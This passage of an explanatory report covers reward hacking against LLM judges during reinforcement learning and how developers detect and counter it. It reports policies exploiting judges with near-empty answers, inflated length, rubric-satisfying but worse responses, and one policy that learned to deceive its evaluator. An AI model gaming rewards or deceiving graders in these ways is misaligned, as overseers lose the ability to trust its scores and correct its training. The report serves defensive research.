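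To remedy this, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on more examples of worthless answers. They took 20,000 questions from the training data for Su and colleagues' judge, had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually introduced a solution without giving one. They labelled these sentences incorrect, added them to the original 160,000 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data.

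The new judge almost never accepted the near-empty answers. Its agreement with people was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Su and colleagues' version, so the additional negative examples didn't make it noticeably too strict. Su and colleagues' training had already produced most of the improvement over general models, but the extra examples removed most of the remaining errors.

Two simpler remedies were less reliable. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote of five lowered the average acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt cut the larger model's rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to 0%, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. It also leaves the judge unable to grade many answers fairly.

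Some newer models are also vulnerable. Lyu and colleagues tested two models released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of their 14 test responses on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected almost all of the responses but accepted one on 84.7% of problems. An average over many kinds of bad response could therefore make a judge look safe when it has one serious weakness.

Negative examples protect only against responses that resemble them, and blocking one exploit can lead the policy to another. In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the first pattern the policy had exploited. A different pattern spread instead, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

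### Responses that grow longer

Longer responses are harder to treat as errors because some questions need them. MiniMax found that the judge for its model M1 preferred longer outputs even when shorter ones were better. Before training the policy, MiniMax tried to correct this by training the judge on examples of varied length and quality, adding adversarial examples and refining the judge's architecture. These measures often failed once reinforcement learning began. One likely reason is that the policy moves towards lengths and styles that were rare in the judge's training data.

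The company therefore monitored response length throughout training. When it found responses growing longer and earning more reward without succeeding at more tasks or reasoning more deeply, it immediately recalibrated the judge. It also reshaped, clipped and normalised the rewards so that extreme scores had less influence on the policy.

Longer reasoning can be a real improvement, so it is essential to compare length with success. MiniMax raised the maximum output from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in a later stage of training. Suppose the average response grows from 600 to 900 words while the reward rises by a tenth. The extra words may be useful if the share of correct answers on checkable problems also rises, but if that share stays the same, the judge is probably rewarding length.

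This comparison is much weaker for creative writing or advice, where no program can measure success and the judge's own score is in doubt. MiniMax does not report how often it recalibrated the judge or how much this reduced the growth in response length. A monitor should also react to sudden drops in length, since responses became shorter in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run.

### A second evaluator outside training

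Developers can also regularly grade the policy with another judge that has no influence on its reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes one such routine. Every 20 training steps, the policy answers a separate set of questions, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the answers. A growing gap between the two scores is the warning sign. A training judge that consistently scores 0.1 higher produces a constant gap of 0.1, but if the gap grows to 0.3, the policy is probably learning something that only the training judge rewards.

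In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the outside evaluator. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the rubric criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

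With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Common mistakes included giving full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, and accepting a claim the response only implied. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

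The outside scores also showed when to stop training. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues found another warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable the policy made those responses with and without the rubric. The difference should shrink as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. This check takes far less computation than running three frontier judges, but it has so far been tried only on rubric training with Qwen policies.

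A second evaluator can miss the problem if it uses the same criteria as the first. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the three-model panel preferred the trained policy's response for 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric. When the same panel compared overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's response for 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A better judge can't fix this, because the policy was satisfying the rubric as written. Developers should have the outside evaluator grade overall quality as well.

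### When the stronger evaluator is wrong too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. A stronger evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others had also learned from the evaluator's reasoning and wrote out their own reasoning before scoring. The researchers then used the small judges to train three policies. The evaluator graded each policy on 1,000 held-out prompts, but these grades did not affect the policy's reward.

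Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually showed severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, but their scores from the evaluator fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the evaluator prevented it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the evaluator's scores rose along with the training reward. Ordinary tests of the judges had not predicted this difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the evaluator slightly less often than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did (85.9 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect), but the evaluator gave far higher scores to the policies trained with the reasoning judge.

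Reasoning judges produced policies with much better scores, but the scores no longer measured quality. The researchers read about 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B policy and found that it had learned to deceive the evaluator instead of answering well. The same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

The outside evaluator in this experiment had little independence, because the training judge had learned from its scores and reasoning. A policy that exploited the judge could easily exploit the evaluator too. The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in training but comes from the same company as GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of models from several companies, like Mahmoud and colleagues', should be harder to exploit, though its members could still share a weakness.

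The study also gives a reason for caution about failure conditions. The researchers had put rules against manipulation in the judge's prompt from the start and later added rules aimed at the specific behaviour they had found, but the judge still missed it. The instructions in *Vero* may have worked because a judge can easily recognise self-praise, and they may work less well against other exploits.

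### Human checks and retraining the judge

Reading a sample of responses exposed an exploit that two strong models had missed. This took little work because the policy was using the same strategy in almost every response. Random checks are less useful early on, when exploits are still rare. A reader of 100 random responses has an 87% chance of seeing at least one exploit if 2% of responses contain one, but only a 39% chance if 0.5% do. Reading the highest-scoring responses, or those on which two judges disagree most, should reveal an exploit sooner, because the training judge gives exploits unusually high scores.

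For image tasks, the reader needs the image as well as the text. Anyone who looked at the screenshot would probably question a gap of exactly 15 pixels. Readers can still miss errors that take expert knowledge to spot, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer that otherwise seems careful.

Developers who adjust a judge using a small set of human labels can also overestimate how well it agrees with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt was tuned on 15 examples until the judge matched the human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, it matched only 51.9%. Developers therefore need fresh labels to test each change to the judge.

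After people find an exploit, they can label examples of it and retrain the judge. This combines the benefits of negative examples and human checks, because the new examples show what the policy is doing now. Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments also support training a judge on the policy's own responses.

Retraining the judge has drawbacks. The new judge may have new flaws, so it needs the same tests as the old one. Rewards from before and after the change are not comparable, so developers need a fixed outside evaluator to tell whether the policy is still improving. The policy also keeps the exploits it has already learned. If every response in a group contains the same exploit and the new judge gives all of them the lowest score, the advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group. Developers can avoid this by returning to a version of the policy from before the exploit spread,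 but they lose whatever the policy has learned since.
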